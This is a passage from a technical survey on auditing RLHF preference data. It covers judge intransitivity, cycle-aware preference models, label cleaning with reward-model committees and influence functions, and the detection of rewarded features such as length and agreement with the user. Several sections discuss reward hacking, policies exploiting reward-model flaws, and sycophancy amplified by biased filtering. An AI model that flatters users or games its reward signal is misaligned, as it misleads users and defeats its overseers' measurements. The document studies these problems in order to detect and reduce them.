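With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models clearly differed in quality, and 8.5% did when they were closely matched. The second measure also rose, from 0.112 to 0.143. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21–23% of instructions however well matched the models were, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Changing the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

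Position bias doesn't explain every cycle. GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where none of its verdicts changed when the order of the responses was swapped. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to the judge applying different criteria to different pairs. This is plausible, but a verdict that stays the same after a swap can still be a mistake.

The order of responses within a pair can also hide or create cycles. A judge that always picks the first response produces no cycles if it sees A–B, B–C and A–C, because it picks A, B and A. If the last pair appears as C–A, it picks C, and every triple becomes a cycle.

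The measured rate of intransitivity can depend heavily on how a judge's answers are combined. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked each judge to compare responses in both orders. When they took a verdict from each order and then combined the two, Llama-3.1-8B was intransitive on 23.4% of triples from MT-Bench. When they averaged its probabilities first and then took one verdict, the rate fell to 4.0%. Part of the difference probably comes from ties, since opposite verdicts in the two orders combine into a tie, and the paper counts some patterns with ties as intransitive.

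The same paper reports a rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o's labels on 1,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt. The researchers had discarded Nectar's original GPT-4 labels, which came from ranked lists and so could not have formed cycles.

In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, the rates are higher:

| Source | Judge | Intransitivity rate |
|---|---|---|
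| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, on MT-Bench | 0.3–2.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, on Nectar prompts | 2.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, on MT-Bench | 2.3–23.4% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

The last three rows may use a different denominator. *LFQA-HP-1M* calls a triple untestable if the response that appears in the first two comparisons wins both, because the third comparison can't complete a cycle. If the rates exclude these triples, coin flips would produce cycles in about 33% of the rest, not 25%.

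Wang and colleagues hold that transitivity is generally a sign of a more capable judge. Their results and those of Xu and colleagues fit this view when the gap in ability is large, but transitivity is a less reliable sign when the gap is small. Gemini-2.5 is newer than GPT-4o, yet its intransitivity rate was three times as high. When Wang and colleagues stopped Llama-3.1-8B from reasoning before its verdict, its intransitivity rate on MT-Bench fell from 4.0% to 2.3%. Its accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 76.5%, so an auditor who chose between the two versions by counting cycles would pick the less accurate one.

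### Removing the labels that cause cycles

If cycles are mostly caused by errors, deleting them should improve the data. In the example file, deleting all 40 cyclic triples would remove 120 labels. If 16% of all labels are wrong and the errors are evenly spread, about 46 of the deleted labels would be wrong and 74 right. The error rate would fall from 16% in the full file to about 12.5% in the remaining triples. Two thirds of the wrong labels would remain, because most errors only swap two neighbours in the ranking, which doesn't create a cycle.

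Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tested a more selective filter on data for training a judge. Qwen2.5-Max, a large model, compared answers from 14 models to AlpacaEval's questions. For each question, the filter has three steps:

1. Find every group of responses in which a chain of wins leads from each response to every other and back. When the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses, the pair counts as a tie, and a chain can cross it in either direction.
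2. Rank the responses within each group by their number of wins, with equal numbers counting as ties.
3. Keep only the labels that match the resulting order.

In a simple three-way cycle, each response has one win, so the filter treats all three as tied and drops every label with a winner. Overall, it removed about 20% of the data. Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on either the full or the filtered data and had it judge answers from seven other models.

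| | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Responses caught in cycles | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with human majority | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Correlation with human ranking of models | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Removing a random 20% of the labels left the share of responses in cycles about the same, so the filter did more than shrink the dataset.

The percentages in the first row are so high because they show the share of responses that belong to a cycle, not the share of triples that are cyclic. If seven responses are ranked perfectly except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to one cycle and the measure gives 100%, though only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. A pair of ties can have the same effect. A judge can sensibly find A and B equally good, and B and C equally good, but prefer A to C, and the measure counts all three responses as part of a cycle.

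The filter made the judge more consistent but hardly any better at predicting what people prefer. Agreement with people rose by 0.6 points on average, and by between 0 and 1.2 points across the five training sets. The test had only about 650 questions, so even the average gain could be due to chance. The judge had probably learned to reproduce the larger model's preferences more consistently, whether or not people share them.

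### Models that can represent cycles

Some researchers would keep the cycles and replace the single score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a preference model that gives each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two numbers, which an auditor can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. One response's advantage over another depends on the lengths of their arrows and the angle from the first to the second:

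advantage of A over B = length of A × length of B × sin(angle from A to B)

Three responses form a cycle if they are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. Each response has an advantage of 0.87 over the next, which the logistic function turns into a 70% chance of winning. If one of the two coordinates is the same for every response, the formula reduces to a difference between scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

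To test the model, the researchers constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on separate qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They changed which quality determined the preferred response from one comparison to the next. The new model predicted 100% of these labels correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50–63%. This shows that the new model can learn deliberately constructed cycles, but it doesn't show that ordinary preference data contains many of them.

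Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that such a model can fail to represent a response that beats everything in a complicated cycle. Their alternative adds an ordinary score to the arrows:

advantage of A over B = (score of A − score of B) + cyclic part

HodgeRank makes the same kind of split between scores and inconsistency. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models can pick out good responses, the combined model beat the better of the two simpler designs by 1.23 points with a small language model and 0.85 points with a larger one. But most of that benchmark involves picking a correct answer from among incorrect ones, a task with no cycles, so the gains could come from the combined model's extra flexibility. Huang and colleagues also found that their cyclic part did not average out to zero as their theory requires, so it may have learned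 some of the ordinary ranking.

An auditor can reasonably treat cycles as noise until the same annotators repeat them or different groups of annotators turn out to have opposing rankings. Cycles are most common with weak judges and, for GPT-4-Turbo, among closely matched responses, which is where noise should produce most of them.

None of these studies varied the share of cycles in a preference dataset and then measured reward hacking in the trained policy. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who trained some policies against their preference model, which allows cycles, and others against a Bradley–Terry reward model, then compared them in 12 settings. The policies trained with the preference model had higher win rates in all 12, but their answers were also longer in all 12, by as much as 65%. After the benchmark corrected for length, they did worse than the Bradley–Terry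 policies in 10. Both models learned from the same labels, so an audit of cycles in the data would not have predicted the difference.

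## Using models to check the labels

Most preference files have two responses per prompt and one label per pair, so an auditor can't count preference cycles or compare annotators. The auditor can still train a reward model on part of the file and check which of the remaining labels disagree with its predictions. Confident learning is a similar method for labels on single responses, whereas a reward model is trained on the pairs themselves.

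### Sorting pairs by score difference

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the file into parts. The example file could become five parts of 10,000 pairs.
2. For each part, train several reward models on the other four, giving each model a different random sample of pairs.
3. Score both responses in every left-out pair and subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. Each model gives one difference per pair.
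4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of these differences.

A mean well below zero suggests that the label is wrong, a mean near zero suggests that the pair is ambiguous, and a mean well above zero suggests that the pair is clear.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, introduced a simpler version. They trained ten reward models on all of Anthropic's helpful–harmless training data, each time in a different order, and then scored the same pairs. They give an example of each kind:

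| The user wants | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean | Standard deviation | Implied chance that the chosen response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient ways to study for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| An outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.003 | 0.22 | 50% |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Offers an address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.99% |

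The last column shows the result of applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the mean. The first label is almost certainly a mistake, and the ten models' scores contradict it even though the models were trained on it. But a model can also memorize a wrong label and reproduce it, so it is better to score pairs that the models weren't trained on.

The standard deviation is smallest for the running routine because the models agree that the two responses are about equal. Wang and colleagues found that it was largest among pairs with very low or very high means. A pair with differences of +3, −3, +2 and −2 would also have a mean of zero, but a person should read it because the models disagree. When all the models learn from the same labels, the standard deviation measures only how much the order of training matters, so it can't reveal a mistake that all ten models have learned.

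The mean was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs. This percentage is not a label noise rate, because even perfect scores would contradict some honest labels on close pairs.

### Flipping the suspicious labels

To check the sorting, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. Its labels matched the originals for 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54% of those with means near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest means.

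They then divided the training pairs into tenths by their means and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths scored below 50% accuracy on validation pairs. Those trained on the next two tenths scored about 50%, and the rest were useful, though the model trained on the highest tenth was not the best. When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest fifth, those pairs became about as useful as ordinary ones.

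The paper treats this as confirmation that the labels were wrong, but the same result could occur if the labels were right and the ten models were biased. Suppose annotators usually choose the longer response, whether or not it is better. The ten models learn this habit, so the lowest-scoring pairs include many in which an annotator sensibly chose a short answer over a padded one. A new reward model trained only on those pairs learns that shorter is better. It then fails on the validation pairs, where the same annotators mostly chose the longer response. Flipping the labels restores its accuracy by teaching it the bias. GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence, since they don't come from the ten models, but GPT-4 may also favor longer responses.

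In a follow-up, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues flipped only the lowest tenth before training a full reward model and a policy. They also tried replacing each label with the probability implied by its mean. In the examples above, this nearly flips the first label and turns the second into an even split. This method changes the labels of ambiguous pairs less than flipping does, but it trains the new reward model to reproduce the old models' predictions.

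Flipping every minority label would also erase honest disagreement between annotators.

### A committee of outside reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used reward models that other groups had already trained. They picked eight with high scores on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and counted how many agreed with each label in Anthropic's data:

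| Models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 8% |
| 1–3 | 14% | 31% |
| 4–7 | 37% | 39% |
| All 8 | 42% | 22% |

The researchers then had three people judge 40 pairs from each of the four groups. Unlike the original annotators, these people could answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. From the explanations, the researchers identified six sources of unreliable labels:

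| Source | Original label contradicted by all eight models and most of the three annotators | Both responses bad | Low agreement between the three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| A question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
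| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Their cleaning rule flips a label if all eight models contradict it. It deletes harmlessness pairs if only one to three models agree with the label, because both responses in these pairs are often bad. It keeps all other pairs, including those on which people disagree about taste or criteria.

This is more careful than flipping everything below a cutoff, but it relies on very few examples. The rule deletes a group that makes up 31% of all harmlessness pairs, and the three annotators read only 20 pairs from that group. The 64% mislabelling figure comes from at most 40 pairs.

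### Keeping only large differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, delete pairs instead of flipping labels. They train one reward model on the full dataset and calculate

preference difference = |score of chosen − score of rejected|

They keep the pairs with the largest values. These pairs have larger and more similar differences on average, which is what the title means by "high and consistent". A single binary label represents a 95–5 preference much better than a 55–45 one, so they expect the clearer pairs to teach a reward model more accurately.

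To test the measure, GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on less than 40% and matched the original labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest differences, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than 50% and matched 83% of the original labels.

The formula doesn't account for whether the reward model agrees with the label. If that model scored the study-advice pair as Wang and colleagues' models did, the preference difference would be 5.86, and the filter would keep the pair and its wrong label. The supporting theory assumes that the chosen response always has at least an even chance of being preferred, so it doesn't cover such mistakes.

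Keeping 40–60% of the pairs worked best, depending on the language model. Keeping fewer usually made the trained policy worse, and Lin and colleagues suspect this was because the reward model had learned too simple a preference. Gooding and Mansoor raised the same concern about selecting for high agreement.

### Adding people to the process

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. The first stage covered about a million pairs. Annotators verified labels with a search engine and other tools, and had a language model run any code. The researchers trained a reward model, found which human-verified pairs it got wrong and searched the unverified pool for similar ones. Language models then labelled those pairs, with human-verified examples in their prompts. The researchers repeated this process eight times.

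The second stage needed no people. One of its filters kept labels that agreed with both a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs and either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 when they also had task-specific guidelines and outside tools. Flipping labels in the discarded pool and adding those pairs back further improved the largest reward model in the study.

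### Whether a pair helps on validation data

The difference between a model's scores for the two responses in a pair shows whether the model ranks them the same way as the label. An influence function estimates whether training on that pair would improve the model's performance on a separate validation set. To measure this directly for every pair in the example file, an auditor would have to train one model on the full file and 50,000 more, each with a different pair left out.

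The estimate uses gradients instead. A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. In its simplest form,

influence of a pair ≈ (average gradient on validation pairs) · (gradient on this pair)

A training pair's influence is the dot product of its gradient and the validation gradient, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and its validation gradient is (3, 1). A pair with gradient (2, 0) has an influence of 6, so a training step of size 0.01 on it lowers the validation loss by about 0.06. A pair with gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −2, so the same step raises the loss by about 0.02. Flipping a pair's label reverses the direction of its gradient, so training on the second pair with its label flipped would lower the loss.

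Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, calculated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small language models, using 3,000 other pairs for validation. They divided the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third separately. On 300 test pairs, the low-influence third made the models worse, while the middle third improved them steadily. The high-influence third helped at first, but then the test loss rose even as the chosen responses' average lead over the rejected ones grew, a sign that the models were overfitting to some pairs at the expense of others.

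The researchers therefore keep the pairs in the middle of the range. They reason that the validation labels are also imperfect, so a pair that fits them extremely well isn't necessarily good.

Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a billion-parameter model. Two faster measures took five minutes together. One is the score difference that DPO implies, calculated from the policy's and reference's probabilities. The other is how much lower the pair's loss is under a model trained on the validation set. Both correlated with influence, so score differences and influence functions partly measure the same thing.

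Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a pair depends on the model being trained. The measures that need little compute selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap between models from the same family. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores also affected models differently. On Vicuna-Bench, a small benchmark of open-ended questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 74% to 80% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62% to 52%.

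Whether a pair helps a particular model doesn't show whether its label is correct. A correct label about a drug dose may teach nothing to a model that already knows the dose, while a label that prefers the wrong dose is an error whichever model is trained on it. An auditor who deletes pairs because they don't help one model shouldn't describe them as errors or assume that the next model won't need them.

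Auditors can also use influence functions to find labels that reflect a particular bias. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from Anthropic's data and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favor longer responses. Their validation set contained 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was both helpful and short, so labels that favored length without good reason tended to raise the validation loss. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.2% of the labels to favor sycophancy and used 171 validation pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and objective. In both experiments, influence functions detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors did.

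### What improved after the repairs

These studies measured different outcomes, so their results aren't directly comparable:

| Source | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, lowest tenth flipped | GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on 100 harmful prompts | 10 wins | 66 wins |
| Wang and colleagues, lowest tenth flipped | GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on 100 requests for help | 20 wins | 20 wins |
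| Yeh and colleagues | GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 prompts | 23% wins | 77% wins or ties |
| Yeh and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting labels, each model on its own test set | 72% | 83% |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, judged by GPT-4 | 80% | 90% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, flipped pairs added | Average on seven reward-model benchmarks | 85.8 | 88.6 |
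| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate against the model before preference training, judged by a language model | 78% | 84% |
| Min and colleagues | Mislabelled pairs among 100 flagged in the original data, judged by people | – | 47 |

A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether cleaning worked. Yeh and colleagues' cleaned test set is easier to predict because the cleaning flipped or removed labels that reward models tend to contradict. Accuracy on the original labels may not reflect an improvement. Lin and colleagues' filter left it about the same, while the policy's win rate rose by 10 points. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the reward model gives to the recorded winner, did rise, but it can increase just because the model has become more confident.

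The policy results are more relevant, but language models did the judging, and similar models were often involved in the cleaning. For instance, Yeh and colleagues name UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, as typical training data for outside reward models like theirs. A policy trained on data cleaned with such reward models may win partly because its responses are closer to the kind GPT-4 rates highly.

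None of these studies tracked whether quality, measured by an independent standard, fell as the reward rose. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the original reward model, the policy's divergence from the reference rose sharply and erratically late in training, whereas with the cleaned reward models it rose steadily. That suggests more stable training, though a policy can also move steadily toward exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

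### When the checker shares the bias

The main objection to all these methods is that they are circular. A reward model that has learned a bias from the labels will score the labels that reflect that bias as correct and flag the ones that don't. Deleting or flipping the flagged labels then makes the bias stronger.

In the example file, the response that agrees with the user's opinion wins 60% of otherwise equal pairs. A reward model learns to favor it by 0.41 points, so it contradicts the other 40% of these labels. Take 100 such pairs, and suppose the auditor's cutoff catches half of the contradicted labels:

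| What the auditor does | Wins for agreeing with the user | Wins for the other response | Score advantage for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Deletes the flagged labels | 60 | 20 | 1.10 |
| Flips the flagged labels | 80 | 20 | 1.39 |

With β = 0.1, a fully optimized policy would multiply the odds of agreeing with the user by about 58 if trained on the original data and by about 59,000 if trained on the filtered data. The filtered data would also seem cleaner, because a reward model that always favored agreement would predict 75% of the labels correctly, up from 60%.

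Lin and colleagues checked for such side effects by testing their filtered Llama-2 reward models for sycophancy and other unwanted preferences. They found slightly less of these overall than in the baseline, but the results fluctuated a lot with the share of data kept, so this is only weak reassurance.

Checking labels with influence functions can be circular too. Zhang and colleagues took their validation pairs from the same dataset as their training pairs. If the labels in that dataset favor longer responses, training pairs that teach a model to write longer responses will appear helpful.

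Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they have similar biases. Jin and colleagues had six language models from different developers judge the same 300 pairs as their three PhD students. The models agreed on 90–96% of pairs, compared with 77–80% for the students. Jin and colleagues interpret the models' high agreement as a sign of reliability, but shared biases would produce it too.

Agreement between models and people can help separate these explanations. If everyone's errors were independent, the formula from the discussion of label noise would give error rates of about 4% for the models and 12% for the students. A model and a student should then agree on about 85% of pairs, but on average they agreed on 83%. The lower figure would fit models that are wrong on 6% of pairs and often make the same mistakes. However, with only 300 pairs, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.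 The comparison also would not reveal a bias that the models and students share.

One response to the objection is to use more varied checkers. This helps against mistakes that only one model makes. Yeh and colleagues' committee was varied enough to split on 56% of the labels. Variety helps much less against preferences that the models share, since open reward models tend to have similar origins. The Skywork researchers found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or were fine-tuned on very similar data.

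Models trained on other data are a better choice for checking labels than models trained on the dataset being audited. Yeh and colleagues also tried cleaning Anthropic's data with eight models trained on that same data in different orders, much as Wang and colleagues had done. In GPT-4o's comparisons, policies trained on the result did clearly worse than policies trained on data cleaned by the committee of outside models. Outside models are less likely to repeat a quirk of one group of annotators, such as a fondness for follow-up questions, though they may still share a general bias toward long answers.

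Human-verified pairs are the most convincing remedy because they add information the checker didn't have. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can ignore style, an earlier Skywork model scored 49% and the new model of the same size scored 87%. The new model also had far more training data, so better curation doesn't explain the whole gain, but there is no sign that the process strengthened the model's stylistic biases.

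Even so, verified pairs protect only against biases that the reviewers noticed. Min and colleagues had to suspect a preference for length before they could build a validation set of short answers. Such a set is also biased, since it can make a label look wrong when the longer response was better. That may be why people confirmed errors in only 47 of the 100 labels flagged in the original data.

Reviewers should also read some pairs that the checker approved, without knowing which pairs were flagged, because the flagged pairs alone reveal false alarms but not the errors that the checker missed. The auditor can also compare how often responses with a suspected feature win before and after filtering. In the example file, if responses that agree with the user won 60% of the time before filtering and 75% after, that would be a reason to discard the filter.

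## Finding out what the labels reward

An auditor can compare a feature's win rate before and after filtering only if somebody thought to check that feature. To find features to check, the auditor can look for expressed preferences, which are features of responses that predict which response the labels favor.

### Regressing the label on named features

The simplest method starts from a list of suspects, such as length, formatting, agreement with the user and refusal. For each pair, the auditor records +1 if response A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. For length, the difference in words works better. A logistic regression then finds the coefficients α that best predict the labels from the differences φ:

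P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that adds up features, so the coefficients are in points of score. In the example file, agreeing with the user adds 0.41 points, which multiplies a response's odds of winning by e^0.41, or about 1.5. That raises a 50% chance of winning to 60%, but a 90% chance to only 93%.

The regression needs to include all the suspected features at once because features occur together. Suppose annotators pick the longer response 65% of the time and don't care about lists, but a response with a list is longer than the other response in 80% of pairs. Responses with lists then win 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35%, or 59%, of the time. A regression on lists alone gives them a coefficient of 0.36, which falls to zero once the auditor adds length.

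Even with controls, a coefficient shows a correlation, not the annotators' reasons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, not a name earlier in the alphabet, but the standard preference model treats both differences as possible causes.

A reward model can learn a correlation between a feature and the preference labels whether or not the feature caused the annotators' choices. For example, annotators might look up drug doses and choose the correct answer, which usually also has citations. A reward model that can't tell a right dose from a wrong one can still detect citations, so it learns to reward them. The auditor should report this pattern even though the annotators chose correctly.

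### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known analysis of this kind. It used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Claude 2 suggested features, and GPT-4 judged which response in each pair was more truthful, more polite, better written and so on, or called them equal. A Bayesian logistic regression on 23 features, with a prior that pulled every effect toward zero, predicted 71.3% of held-out labels. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

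No single feature moved the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the strongest features, though the labels also rewarded truthfulness. To test whether this result was stable, Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data at a time and removed other features from the regression. Matching the user stayed near the top, but an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. GPT-4 had judged agreement with the user's explicit and implied views separately. The two coefficients were hard to tell apart, so the researchers reported their combined effect, which probably helped agreement outrank features with only one coefficient.

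A more basic problem is that agreement is often the right response. Suppose half the users' opinions in the example file are sound. The 60% win rate for agreeing could then be the average of 70% when the user is right and 50% when the user is wrong, which would be fairly harmless. It could also be the average of 50% when the user is right and 70% when the user is wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases by having a language model rate how far each response went along with the user, on a seven-step scale, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. The responses came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment (in which annotators from five countries choose among four responses). The margins below are the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less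 agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall margin | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin on contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
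| Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the example file. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, which undercuts the idea that annotators generally teach models to flatter. Their conclusion fits Community Alignment well but not Chatbot Arena, where the margin was larger on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. The margins are also unadjusted, so a preference for longer or warmer responses could account for some of them.

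### Predicting the label from part of the input

Instead of estimating a coefficient, an auditor can hide everything except one feature and see how well a model still predicts the labels. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turned this into a set of tests based on usable information:

usable information = uncertainty without the input − uncertainty with the input

Uncertainty is the average of −log₂ of the probability that a trained model gives to the recorded label on held-out pairs. It is 1 bit when the labels are evenly split and the model gets no input. Suppose a model sees only the lengths, gives the longer response a 65% chance of being preferred, and is right 65% of the time. Its uncertainty is 0.934 bits, so length supplies 0.066 bits of usable information. This amount depends on the model, because a small model may fail to use information that a larger one would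 find.

With T5-base, a small language model, 0.066 bits is what Zhang and colleagues measured for length in SHP, the Reddit dataset:

| What the model sees | Information it adds |
|---|---|
| The full text of both responses | 0.117 bits |
| Only the difference in length | 0.066 bits |
| The text, with the lengths made equal | 0.031 bits |
| The full text, when it already has the length difference | 0.069 bits |
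| The full text, when it already has the equal-length version | 0.073 bits |

Length alone supplies more than half as much information about the labels as the full text does. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, it supplies 0.037 bits, equivalent to guessing the label correctly about 61% of the time. The figures don't add up exactly, partly because T5 can use a length given as a number more easily than one it must work out from the text.

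Each of the five quantities gives two tests, one that passes above a threshold of 0.01 bits and one that passes below it. The auditor decides which result is desirable. For example, profanity should help predict which response is less harmful, but it shouldn't be enough on its own. It passed the test for each in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

Removing a feature can leave traces of it. Zhang and colleagues equalized response lengths by repeating the shorter response until it matched the longer one. A model could learn to spot the repetition and infer which response had been shorter, so the 0.031 bits may still include some information about length.

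Averaging over the whole file also hides features that matter in only a few pairs. A 60% win rate provides 0.029 bits of information. If the two responses differ in agreement with the user in only a tenth of the example file's pairs, the average is 0.003 bits, well under the threshold. Word rarity fell below the threshold in SHP as a whole but exceeded it in some specialist forums, including *askscience*.

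### Compressing the labels into written principles

Both methods need someone to propose the features. In *constitutional AI*, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and search for the principles. They look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible:

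1. Show a language model one labelled pair at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group similar principles by their text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Have the model apply each principle to many pairs and answer "first", "second" or "not relevant".
5. Discard principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that do not help to reproduce the labels. Rank the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones, and keep the top n.

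To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. Each cell shows how often the principle matched the recorded preference when it was relevant, followed by the share of pairs where it was relevant.

| Select the response that … | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
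| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| is overly general and vague | – (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |

In the first row, the model probably picked whichever response was longer, since 97% of pairs are unlikely to contain an overly long one. If so, the row shows a mild preference for longer responses rather than overly long ones.

Reproducing the labels is also weak evidence that a set of principles describes what they reward if the language model would have chosen the same responses anyway. On AlpacaEval's ordinary human labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. The principles had a measurable effect only after the researchers reversed every label. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one written from 65 examples. An auditor should therefore report how much the principles increase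 the model's agreement with the labels.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different constitutions can explain the same labels equally well, and that none shows how annotators reasoned. A constitution is most likely to mislead when there are few labels. For example, they wrote three-principle constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users from 9 and 12 choices, with none left for testing.

### Discovering features with a sparse autoencoder

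Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find the features before looking at the labels. They call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a pair, so that annotators can choose based on it, and an expressed preference if it also predicts the label. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the labels can't show which kind annotators prefer, however many annotators there are.

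The method has three steps.

**Learning the features.** An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers. The researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network has to reconstruct each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four per pair. Because of that limit, each feature tends to capture one recurring contrast. A positive value means response A shows more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

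To name a feature, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs on which the feature is strongly active and ask it to describe how the responses differ. A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. The description's *fidelity* is the correlation between the smaller model's answers and the feature's actual values. The researchers generate five descriptions per feature, keep the best and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.

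A logistic regression estimates each feature's effect on the label while controlling for the difference in word count. Without that control, several features act as proxies for length.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On five of them, they compared its predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same labels. They used AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss, so random guessing gives 0.5.

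| Dataset | Sparse features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (a later version of SHP) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

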